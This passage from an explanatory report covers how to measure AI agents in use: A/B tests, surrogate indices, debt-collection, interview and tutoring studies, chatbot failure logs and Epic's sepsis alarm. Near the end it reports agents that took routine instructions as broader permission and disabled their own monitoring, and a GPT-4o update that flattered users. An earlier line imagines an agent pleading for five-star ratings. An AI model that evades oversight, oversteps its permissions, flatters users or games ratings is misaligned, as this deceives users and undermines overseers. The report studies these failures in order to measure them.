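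The exceptions matter most here. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on it, but after a year they spent more than the control group. A one-week test of the mailbox agent could similarly favour the version that sends too many alerts. In another Facebook test, some users got a feed with fewer protections against low-quality material such as clickbait. They were more active after a month but less active after two years.

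An experiment can also distort the results of the next one, because users remember it. In a Bing experiment, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour still hadn't fully recovered three months later. If a company reuses the same groups for another experiment, it may mistake the lingering effects of the old bug for effects of the new version.

### Predicting the long-term effect

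One way to avoid waiting is to predict the distant outcome from several early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to do this with two sets of data. Older records contain the early and late outcomes but needn't show who received which treatment. The new experiment shows who received which treatment, but only the early outcomes have arrived. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the older records, of people with the same early outcomes and the same background. The estimated long-term effect is then

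average index for version B − average index for version A.

Suppose the airline's records show that passengers who don't need a second contact book 0.5 more flights over the next year than similar passengers who do. Those who leave five stars book 0.2 more than those who don't. In a test, version B raises the share who need no second contact by 4 percentage points and the share who leave five stars by 10. The estimated gain is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04 flights per passenger, or four extra bookings per 100 passengers.

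The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the version a passenger uses affects later bookings only through the early outcomes. If two passengers have the same background and early outcomes, knowing which version each used must not help predict their later bookings. The method also requires that the relationship between early outcomes and later bookings in the older records still holds in the experiment.

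This can fail if an agent changes what an early outcome means. If version B gets its extra five-star ratings by pleading for them, half of the predicted gain will not occur. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on an informative advertisement predict purchases because the people who click are often interested in the product, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without creating any interest. An agent can also have an effect that no early outcome captures. The wedding guest from Lisbon might leave five stars, then learn about the free seat on Monday and never fly with the airline again.

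Using more early outcomes makes the assumption more plausible, but these two data sets aren't enough to test it. Testing it requires waiting for the late outcomes in at least some experiments.

Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed a randomised trial for nine years. In Riverside county, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the whole period. They tried to predict this figure from early results, using records from three other places to build the index:

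| Data used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First three quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| First six quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

The effect on employment was large at first and then faded, so the simple average after six quarters was nearly twice the true figure. The index was far too low after one quarter but very close to the true figure after six. Only the nine-year result could show that six quarters were enough for the index.

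*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in a business setting. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the actual effect.

Long-term effects are harder to predict from early outcomes in most A/B tests than in the job training case. The training programme ended, whereas an airline that adopts an agent keeps using it, so the agent continues to affect passengers after the early outcomes have been measured. Sigerson and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. They also warn that teams can game early measures. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but there is no reason to expect activity on day 60 to rise as well. The experts generally preferred simple early measures that colleagues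 could understand, checked against a few long experiments.

### Debt collectors

A Chinese consumer lender compared AI agents with human callers on an easily recorded outcome, whether borrowers paid. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed the borrowers for a year.

The study used two comparisons. The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers more or less permanently, and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day after the missed payment. Borrowers just below and just above the limit should be very similar, so a jump in repayments at 300 yuan is probably due to the difference in callers. The lender also ran a randomised experiment on a sample of larger debts. AI called half of the borrowers on days 2 to 5, and people called the rest. People handled all of these debts from day 6.

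The table shows how far AI fell short, in percentage points of the overdue amount collected, after a discount for late payment:

| Days after the due date | Small debts left with AI | Larger debts, AI on days 2 to 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised experiment, the gap reached 12 points on day 5, then narrowed quickly but never closed. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues suspect that a call from a machine does lasting damage in itself. When the first call came from an inexperienced person or at a weekend, the shortfall disappeared within days. But those calls were still much more effective than AI's, so a person who collected as poorly as the AI might have done the same damage.

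Some easier measures would have misled the lender. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on AI and on a person within ten seconds, which might suggest that they didn't mind talking to AI. Promises to pay were more informative, since the share of borrowers who made one on the first call they answered was 21 percentage points lower with AI. But counting all promises equally would still have overrated the AI, because a promise made to a person was 20 percentage points more likely to result in payment by the end of the day.

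Even the amount of money collected can be misleading if the lender measures it too early. One upgrade to the AI raised collections over the first five days by 3 points. But the people who took over on day 6 collected 3 points less because the cases left to them were harder, so the total was about the same.

These AI callers worked from scripts in 2021 and 2022 and had obviously synthetic voices, so the size of the gap is little evidence of how the voice agents of 2026 would perform. They also called less often than people did, which explains part of the difference. The study measured repayment, which is the lender's goal. Paying on time can also spare borrowers late fees and a bad credit record, but the study didn't measure how they felt about being chased for the money or what they went without to pay it.

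### Job interviewers

A more recent voice agent did better in a task that required less persuasion. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 applications handled by a recruitment firm. The applications were for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with its AI agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then judged every interview and decided whom to hire.

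Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that AI would do worse.

These are relative increases among all applicants, which makes the retention figure easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 interviews by people lead to 100 offers, 80 starts and 60 workers who are still employed after 30 days. The same number of AI interviews would lead to 112 offers, about 94 starts and 70 remaining workers. In both cases, about three-quarters of those who start are still employed after 30 days. So AI interviews produced more hires, who stayed at about the same rate. This benefits the firm but isn't evidence that each hire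 was better.

An applicant survey would have missed this benefit, because applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly. The number of offers would have suggested a benefit, but it might also have risen if AI interviews had only made weak applicants look good. The 30-day retention figure is some evidence against that, but a month is a short time in a job, and retention doesn't show how well someone does the work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from one provider and one type of job, and that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical problems.

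### Tutors

Two randomised trials of AI tutors got quite different results. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers in half of 48 maths classrooms to use the Gemini tutor in half of their weekly lessons (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) studied pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools who used Khan Academy, an online practice service, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions.

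| Trial | Size | Time | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Eight weeks | Maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | 18 schools | Two school years | Maths achievement | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

An effect of +0.26 would move an average pupil ahead of about 60 per cent of the comparison group, compared with only about 53 per cent for an effect of +0.07.

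The Sierra Leone result is less precise than it would have been if Google had assigned the 1,763 pupils individually rather than by classroom. Pupils in the same classroom share a teacher and tend to have similar results. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between classrooms, the trial would be about as informative as one that assigned 390 pupils individually. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was also testing its own product, although it registered the trial in advance.

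In Tennessee, the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the tutor may have added very little. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasised a different figure from the study, 0.14 standard deviations, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That is a reasonable estimate of what the service can do for a pupil who uses it properly. A school deciding whether to buy it should expect the smaller figure, because some of its pupils will not use it properly.

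The share of pupils who used the tutor would have been a poor guide to the gains in these trials. Nearly every Tennessee pupil with access to Khanmigo tried it at least once, but "engagement was thin", according to Oreopoulos and Low, quoted in LA School Report. In Sierra Leone, only 69 per cent of pupils engaged with the tutor, but the measured gain was larger. The pupils, tests and teaching also differed, so the comparison can't explain the difference in gains.

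More detailed counts of activity have the same problem. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), a human helper raised young pupils' engagement with an AI reading tutor by 71 to 80 per cent, but usage stayed low and results did not improve. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 pupils, in which those with AI support attempted fewer practice questions but answered a larger share of them correctly, so counting only the questions attempted would have made the support look harmful.

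Test scores are proxies as well, and eight weeks is too short to show whether pupils remember the maths a year later.

### What random assignment can't fix

An A/B test can compare only recorded outcomes. If version B of the flight agent omits the free seat more often than version A does, its passengers lose more money, but neither group's records include the 340 euros. Passengers who never learn about the seat don't complain about it, so a test that counted complaints could favour version B. The airline could phone a random sample from each group and compare what passengers paid with what they were entitled to.

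In a field experiment, one version of an agent can affect the people assigned to the other version. Suppose 200 stranded passengers want the last 100 seats, and half use version A of the agent while half use version B. Version B books faster and gets seats for 60 of its passengers, leaving 40 for version A's passengers. The test shows a gain of 20 percentage points. If the airline then gives everyone version B, there are still only 100 seats, so the gain disappears. This effect may also have inflated the interview results, if applicants in the two groups were competing for a fixed number of vacancies.

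The airline can partly solve this by assigning all the passengers of a cancelled flight to one version. As with the classrooms, it then has far fewer independent units and needs a larger or longer test. It also can't learn anything about people who don't use the chat during the test, such as passengers who gave up on it last year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short tests contain too many frequent users and may entirely miss people who don't use the service that week.

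Even a very large test can miss a rare harm. Suppose version A seriously harms one passenger in 10,000 and version B harms two. With 100,000 passengers in each group, the airline should expect about 10 cases with A and 20 with B. With so few cases, the test would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not, even if the airline recorded every one.

Slow harms are also hard to measure because the airline normally gives everyone the winning version when a test ends, which leaves no comparison group. It could keep a small group on the old version for a year or two, but it will probably change the prompt and the underlying model several times during that period. Any difference between the groups will then reflect all of those changes, so if passengers with the newer agents are worse off, the airline will still have to work out which change was responsible.

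## Observational studies: conversation logs and alarm records

After a live test ends, the operator still has the records of ordinary use. These cover everyone who uses the agent, including people who would never join an experiment. But users chose for themselves how to use the agent, and a log contains only what passed through the system.

### Failures without complaints

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used such records to estimate how often a chatbot fails without the user objecting. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Language models judged that 62,557 of the conversations (63 per cent) involved some kind of failure:

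| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: something went wrong and the user gave no sign of it | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that monitoring for complaints would catch only 12 per cent of failures. The figure should be 21 per cent, because the mixed conversations also contain a complaint, but nearly four-fifths of failures would still go undetected.

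The tagging had two stages. In the first, three models went through each conversation turn by turn and looked for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. In the second, an LLM judge read only a short report of those signals, including where the three models had disagreed, and decided whether the conversation had failed and how. Potts and Sudhof adopted this method after comparing two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 10,000 conversations. The table shows how often the judges agreed, with kappa (the chance-corrected measure used in PARADISE) in brackets. A "walkaway" is a conversation that the user abandons with the problem unsolved.

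| What the judges read | Agreement on whether and how it failed | Agreement on walkaways |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 86% (0.62) | 49% (0.16) |
| The report of signals | 94% (0.84) | 91% (0.81) |
| Both | 91% (0.77) | 79% (0.59) |

The judges agreed more when they read the report, but that doesn't make them more accurate, because the report had already settled the hard questions. The models that wrote the reports often disagreed about those questions, with a kappa of only 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error and 0.20 for whether it had assumed something about the request without saying so. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations to develop their categories, but they don't report how often the judges agree with people. Both work at Bigspin AI, and they recommend the categories for monitoring AI products.

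The 79 per cent figure also depends on how long the conversations were. In 63 per cent of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. Among longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures were invisible.

The paper's counts imply that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof conclude otherwise from the 50 per cent rate in longer conversations. If half the failures in longer conversations were invisible, the other half were visible or mixed. The whole sample contained only 13,189 visible and mixed failures, so longer conversations had at most that many invisible ones. The other 36,000 or so invisible failures, nearly three-quarters of the total, must have come from one-message conversations. For a support agent, whose users normally send several messages, 50 per cent is the better guide, and it is still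 high enough to make complaints a poor measure of failure.

Because the chatbots in WildChat are now old, Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the four, went ahead without asking a needed question in 22 per cent of cases, down from 40 per cent for the original chatbots. But it gave more than the user had asked for in 28 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent.

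A large improvement is very plausible, though its size is uncertain. Opus 4.6 was grading its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and it may overlook mistakes it would make itself. The starting figure of 41.7 per cent is also well below the figure of about 57 per cent implied by the main sample's counts for one-message conversations, so the absolute rates are rough. Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

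### Users who leave without a word

Walkaways were the most common kind of failure in the study. They are also the hardest to judge because, according to the LLM judge's instructions, the sign of a walkaway is the absence of a signal.

Intercom's billing rules for Fin treat silence in nearly the opposite way. Suppose a passenger asks the flight agent how heavy her cabin bag can be, and she leaves after the agent gives the limits for two of the airline's three fares. Under Fin's rules, this is an assumed resolution, but an LLM judge could reasonably call it a walkaway because the answer was incomplete. If she holds one of those two fares, she got what she needed, but the transcript doesn't show which fare she has.

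Leaving abruptly should therefore not count as a failure by itself. An operator would be more accurate to record these conversations as unknown and then follow up on a sample of them. Suppose 400 of the airline's passengers leave the chat abruptly. If the airline phones 100 of them and 60 say their problem was solved, the true share among all 400 is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. This estimate could still be wrong if passengers with a grievance are more likely to answer the phone.

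Other categories need less guesswork. In a "confidence trap", the chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. A reviewer can check the statement against the fare rules. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot competently answers a question the user didn't ask. Both were common, and a system that monitors only complaints would detect neither.

Complaints also depend on whether users can spot a mistake. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof think this is because programmers can test an answer and tend to object when it doesn't work. An operator that ranked its agent's topics by complaints might therefore focus on the topic where users are best able to protect themselves.

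### Detecting dissatisfaction from what users type

Users who stay may also be unhappy without saying so. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. In the 107 English conversations with ChatGPT it used, users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, which most conversation logs don't record. Of the 824 messages studied, 147 (17.8 per cent) came straight after such an answer.

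The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over all levels of detector strictness. Flagging at random scores 17.8 per cent, while the best methods scored about 33 per cent, so about one in three of the messages they flagged would come from a dissatisfied user. These methods could help a team choose which chats to read, but they are much too inaccurate to use as a performance measure.

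| Method | Reads the chatbot's answer | Reads the user's next message | Reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small model trained for the task | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions only | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

GPT-5.1 did little better than chance when it read only the chatbot's answer, and its predictions were worse when it read the user's message and the answer together than when it read the message alone. Saito and colleagues think the model may mistake an ordinary change of subject for annoyance. Operators who ask an LLM judge whether the customer seemed satisfied may therefore get unreliable answers, although newer models may do better.

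The signs of dissatisfaction were often slight. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then typed only "SHORTER". Comparing each message with the user's previous one helped some methods detect dissatisfaction in English, because dissatisfied users often changed their style. It didn't help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but those samples were tiny, with six conversations in Spanish. The English sample was also small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task easier.

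A method that reads the next message can't detect anything about users who don't send one, so it would miss every walkaway.

### Heavy use and wellbeing

Logs show how much people use an agent, so researchers can compare how heavy and light users are doing. Two studies from 2026 did this for chatbots that people talk to about their lives and found opposite patterns.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how much the chatbots were part of users' daily lives, how much people used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on any of these tended to score high again a year later, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing.

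The association was very small. Users whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation higher had wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, an indirect association through their continued use. This is less than 0.06 of a point on the survey's seven-point scale. Early use had no clear direct link to later wellbeing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that using chatbots reduces the time people spend with others. At the second survey, chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between chatbot use and wellbeing of about −0.02.

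The other study concerns Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support made by Slingshot AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,284 new users who answered questions in the app at the start and again after four weeks. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and their sleep, relationships and number of days out of the house also improved. To check whether the chatbot was inflating users' opinions of themselves, the study measured their agreement with "I have special abilities that others do not" and found no change.

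People who used Ash on more days reported somewhat better functioning at week four, after adjusting for their starting level. Ten extra days of use was associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. Days of use accounted for about 1 per cent of the remaining variation between users. The number of messages had no clear association with functioning, so a team that measured engagement by messages would have missed this weak pattern.

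Neither study shows how the chatbot affected its users. In the companion study, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who loses friends may feel worse and then turn to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues simulated chatbot use between the surveys, and the association between use and wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to use a year earlier. This result is about equally consistent with low wellbeing leading people to use the chatbot and with the chatbot lowering their wellbeing.

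The same problem arises with Ash. People who are recovering may have more energy to keep using the app, and people it doesn't help may stop. The overall improvement is also hard to interpret, because many people download the app when they feel especially bad and would feel better a month later anyway.

An app that does nothing can appear to help if users who got worse are less likely to answer the final survey. Suppose that over a month 500 users happen to gain one point and 500 happen to lose one. If 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second answer the final survey, the results will show 300 gains and 150 losses, an average improvement of 0.33 points. Ash's study included only people who completed both surveys, and they used the app more than typical users did. The companion study lost 63 per cent of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website.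 Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but no such correction can account for differences that the first survey didn't measure.

The studies also differ in who ran them. Zhang and colleagues work at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Oxford universities and had no access to Character.AI's internal data. Two of the four researchers on the Ash study work for Slingshot AI, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed pay or funding from several organisations, including Slingshot. The Ash researchers acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Still, the company concludes from this result that users should be encouraged to come back regularly, which is clearly in its interest.

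The two findings don't really conflict, since they concern different products, people and lengths of time. But they show that an operator can't assume more use is either good or bad for its users. Slingshot could learn more by sending reminders to a random half of its users and then surveying everyone, including those who had stopped using the app. Randomised trials have given clearer results. For example, a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found almost no difference in wellbeing between users of warm and cool chatbots.

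### Epic's first sepsis alarm

The longest record of a monitoring agent in use comes from hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The software reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

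Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported that it performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

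At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of only 33 per cent. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged. This ratio is probably the most useful of these figures, since an alarm adds little if the doctor has already started treatment.

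Much of the difference from Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for predicting something the doctor had noticed.

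Epic replied that a higher threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67 per cent of cases. It would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

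### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adapt to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the alarm caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could be tested on.

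| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

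The new version of the Epic sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. But the alarm threshold that suited Emory would have missed many more cases at Michigan, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The alarm was least accurate at the two specialist centres, where sepsis was most common. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first version.

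The last row is calculated from the published figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This is fair when testing the model's predictions, but those patients still had sepsis and got no usable warning, so a hospital should count them as missed events. At Michigan, the exclusion left 70 per cent of cases. The model caught 60 per cent of those, or 42 per cent of all cases.

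The unit of counting matters here as much as it did for the heart monitor in *VitalAgent*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction was counted. Staff deal with individual alerts, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The hospital-stay figure is more relevant to decisions such as which patients to put on a watch list.

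### Which patients had sepsis, and when

Doctors don't all agree on who has sepsis, and researchers with hundreds of thousands of records need a rule that a computer can apply. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared three such rules at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing staff its scores.

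| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row uses the same patients and scores, and only the answer key changes. So a vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 while a critic truthfully reports 0.85.

The overall figures also include many easy cases. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. This is the group in which the hospital most needs the alarm to distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

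Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood test for lactic acid before the patient meets the formal definition. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactic acid order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This suggests that much of the model's apparent predictive ability came from scores recorded after staff were already concerned. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUC under the same definition, so the result depends heavily on which action is treated as the first sign of suspicion.

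Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a smaller drop. When they moved the deadline to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactic acid or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. For the patients it correctly flagged, the alarm typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. So the second version probably gives some useful warning in at least some hospitals, provided someone acts on the alert.

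### Staff who stop responding

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones, has already ended the use of some sepsis alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes a hospital whose first alarm used a simple rule and went off falsely so often that clinicians disengaged from it. The team chose a threshold for the replacement that was meant to avoid this, and accepted that it would catch 76 per cent of cases instead of the target of 80 per cent.

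Alert fatigue also depends on how busy people are. The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. In decision analysis terms, interruptions had become more harmful, so the right threshold for sending an alert had risen.

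Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. They suggest having a nurse check flagged patients at the bedside before anyone else is interrupted. That could work well, but the hospital then has to count the nurse's time as part of the work the alarm creates.

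The number of alerts that staff dismiss is an unreliable measure of false alarms. A tired nurse might dismiss a correct alert, and a cautious doctor might order tests after a wrong one. If an operator retrained its alarm on those responses, the alarm's predictions would reflect the staff's habits as well as the signs of sepsis.

### Alarms that change their own record

When a hospital responds to a good alarm by treating the patient, the treatment can prevent the event the alarm predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows how this makes a useful alarm look bad. In the paper's example, the alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alarm, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would develop the condition.

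| Flagged cases prevented by treatment | Flagged patients who develop it | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Nine in ten | 4 | 4% | 29% |

The alarm is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, it prevents serious illness in 36 people, yet a manager who looked only at its apparent accuracy might turn it off. Ansari and colleagues simulated such feedback with an alarm that raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. The alarm's measured precision was off by about 65 per cent of the true value, and its measured sensitivity by about 40 per cent.

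They also derive a correction:

true precision = apparent precision + (share of all patients in whom the alarm prevented the condition) / (share of all patients flagged).

In the second row, the alarm flagged 10 per cent of the 1,000 patients and prevented 20 cases, so the true precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. Knowing how many cases the alarm prevented requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which the records can't fully provide because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or visit, whereas Epic's alarm makes one every 15 minutes.

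Sepsis alarms can also inflate their own measured precision. The Sepsis-3 definition identifies a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which doctors are likely to place after an alert. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients really have sepsis, and another ten have failing organs for a different reason. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for those ten as a precaution, the record will show 30 cases of sepsis, and the alarm's precision will appear to be 30 per cent instead of 20.

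Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about the first version in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Wong and colleagues acknowledge it for the second, though they find it somewhat reassuring that recorded sepsis didn't become more common after the switch. But all four health systems had already been using the first version, so this comparison can show only that recorded cases didn't increase when the new alarm replaced the old one, not how many there would have been with no alarm.

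The definition also leaves out anyone who had sepsis but never got cultures and antibiotics. If the alarm doesn't fire and the doctors also miss the sepsis, the record contains no missed event, so the alarm's sensitivity looks higher than it is. The mailbox agent's sensitivity is overstated in the same way if its user labels only the urgent messages they happened to see.

Measuring what happens to patients avoids some of these problems, but the evidence is thin. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does. They cite a randomised trial from 2022 in which a sepsis alarm for emergency doctors and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics, which is a good sign but still a proxy for survival.

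Even death rates can mislead if the alarm affects who counts as a patient with sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 15 of the patients die. A new alarm leads doctors to test more people, which adds 25 mild cases, all of whom survive. The death rate falls from 15 to 12 per cent, although the alarm has saved no lives. Deaths among all patients who arrived with a suspected infection would be a safer measure, as long as the hospital identifies those patients from information recorded before any alert.

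Dutta and colleagues ran an alarm silently, which gives a record that the alarm can't have influenced. This works well before launch but not afterwards, when staff rely on the alerts. A hospital could then withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once the alarm is part of normal care. The stakes are usually lower for the mailbox agent. With the user's permission, it could delay a random one in twenty of its alerts until the end of the day, then ask the user to label those messages and a random sample of the ones it had judged unimportant.

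## Case reports: measures that misled the people running a service

A case report describes what went wrong in one service, often in the words of the organisation that ran it. It can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, including staff arguments that conversation logs don't record. Case reports are a poor guide to how common a failure is, because most organisations never publish their mistakes and journalists prefer the dramatic ones. An organisation that publishes its failures can also look worse than one that stays quiet. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them broader permission than intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Other operators may have had similar problems without reporting them.

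### A ChatGPT update that testers doubted and users liked

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes included better use of memory and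 fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

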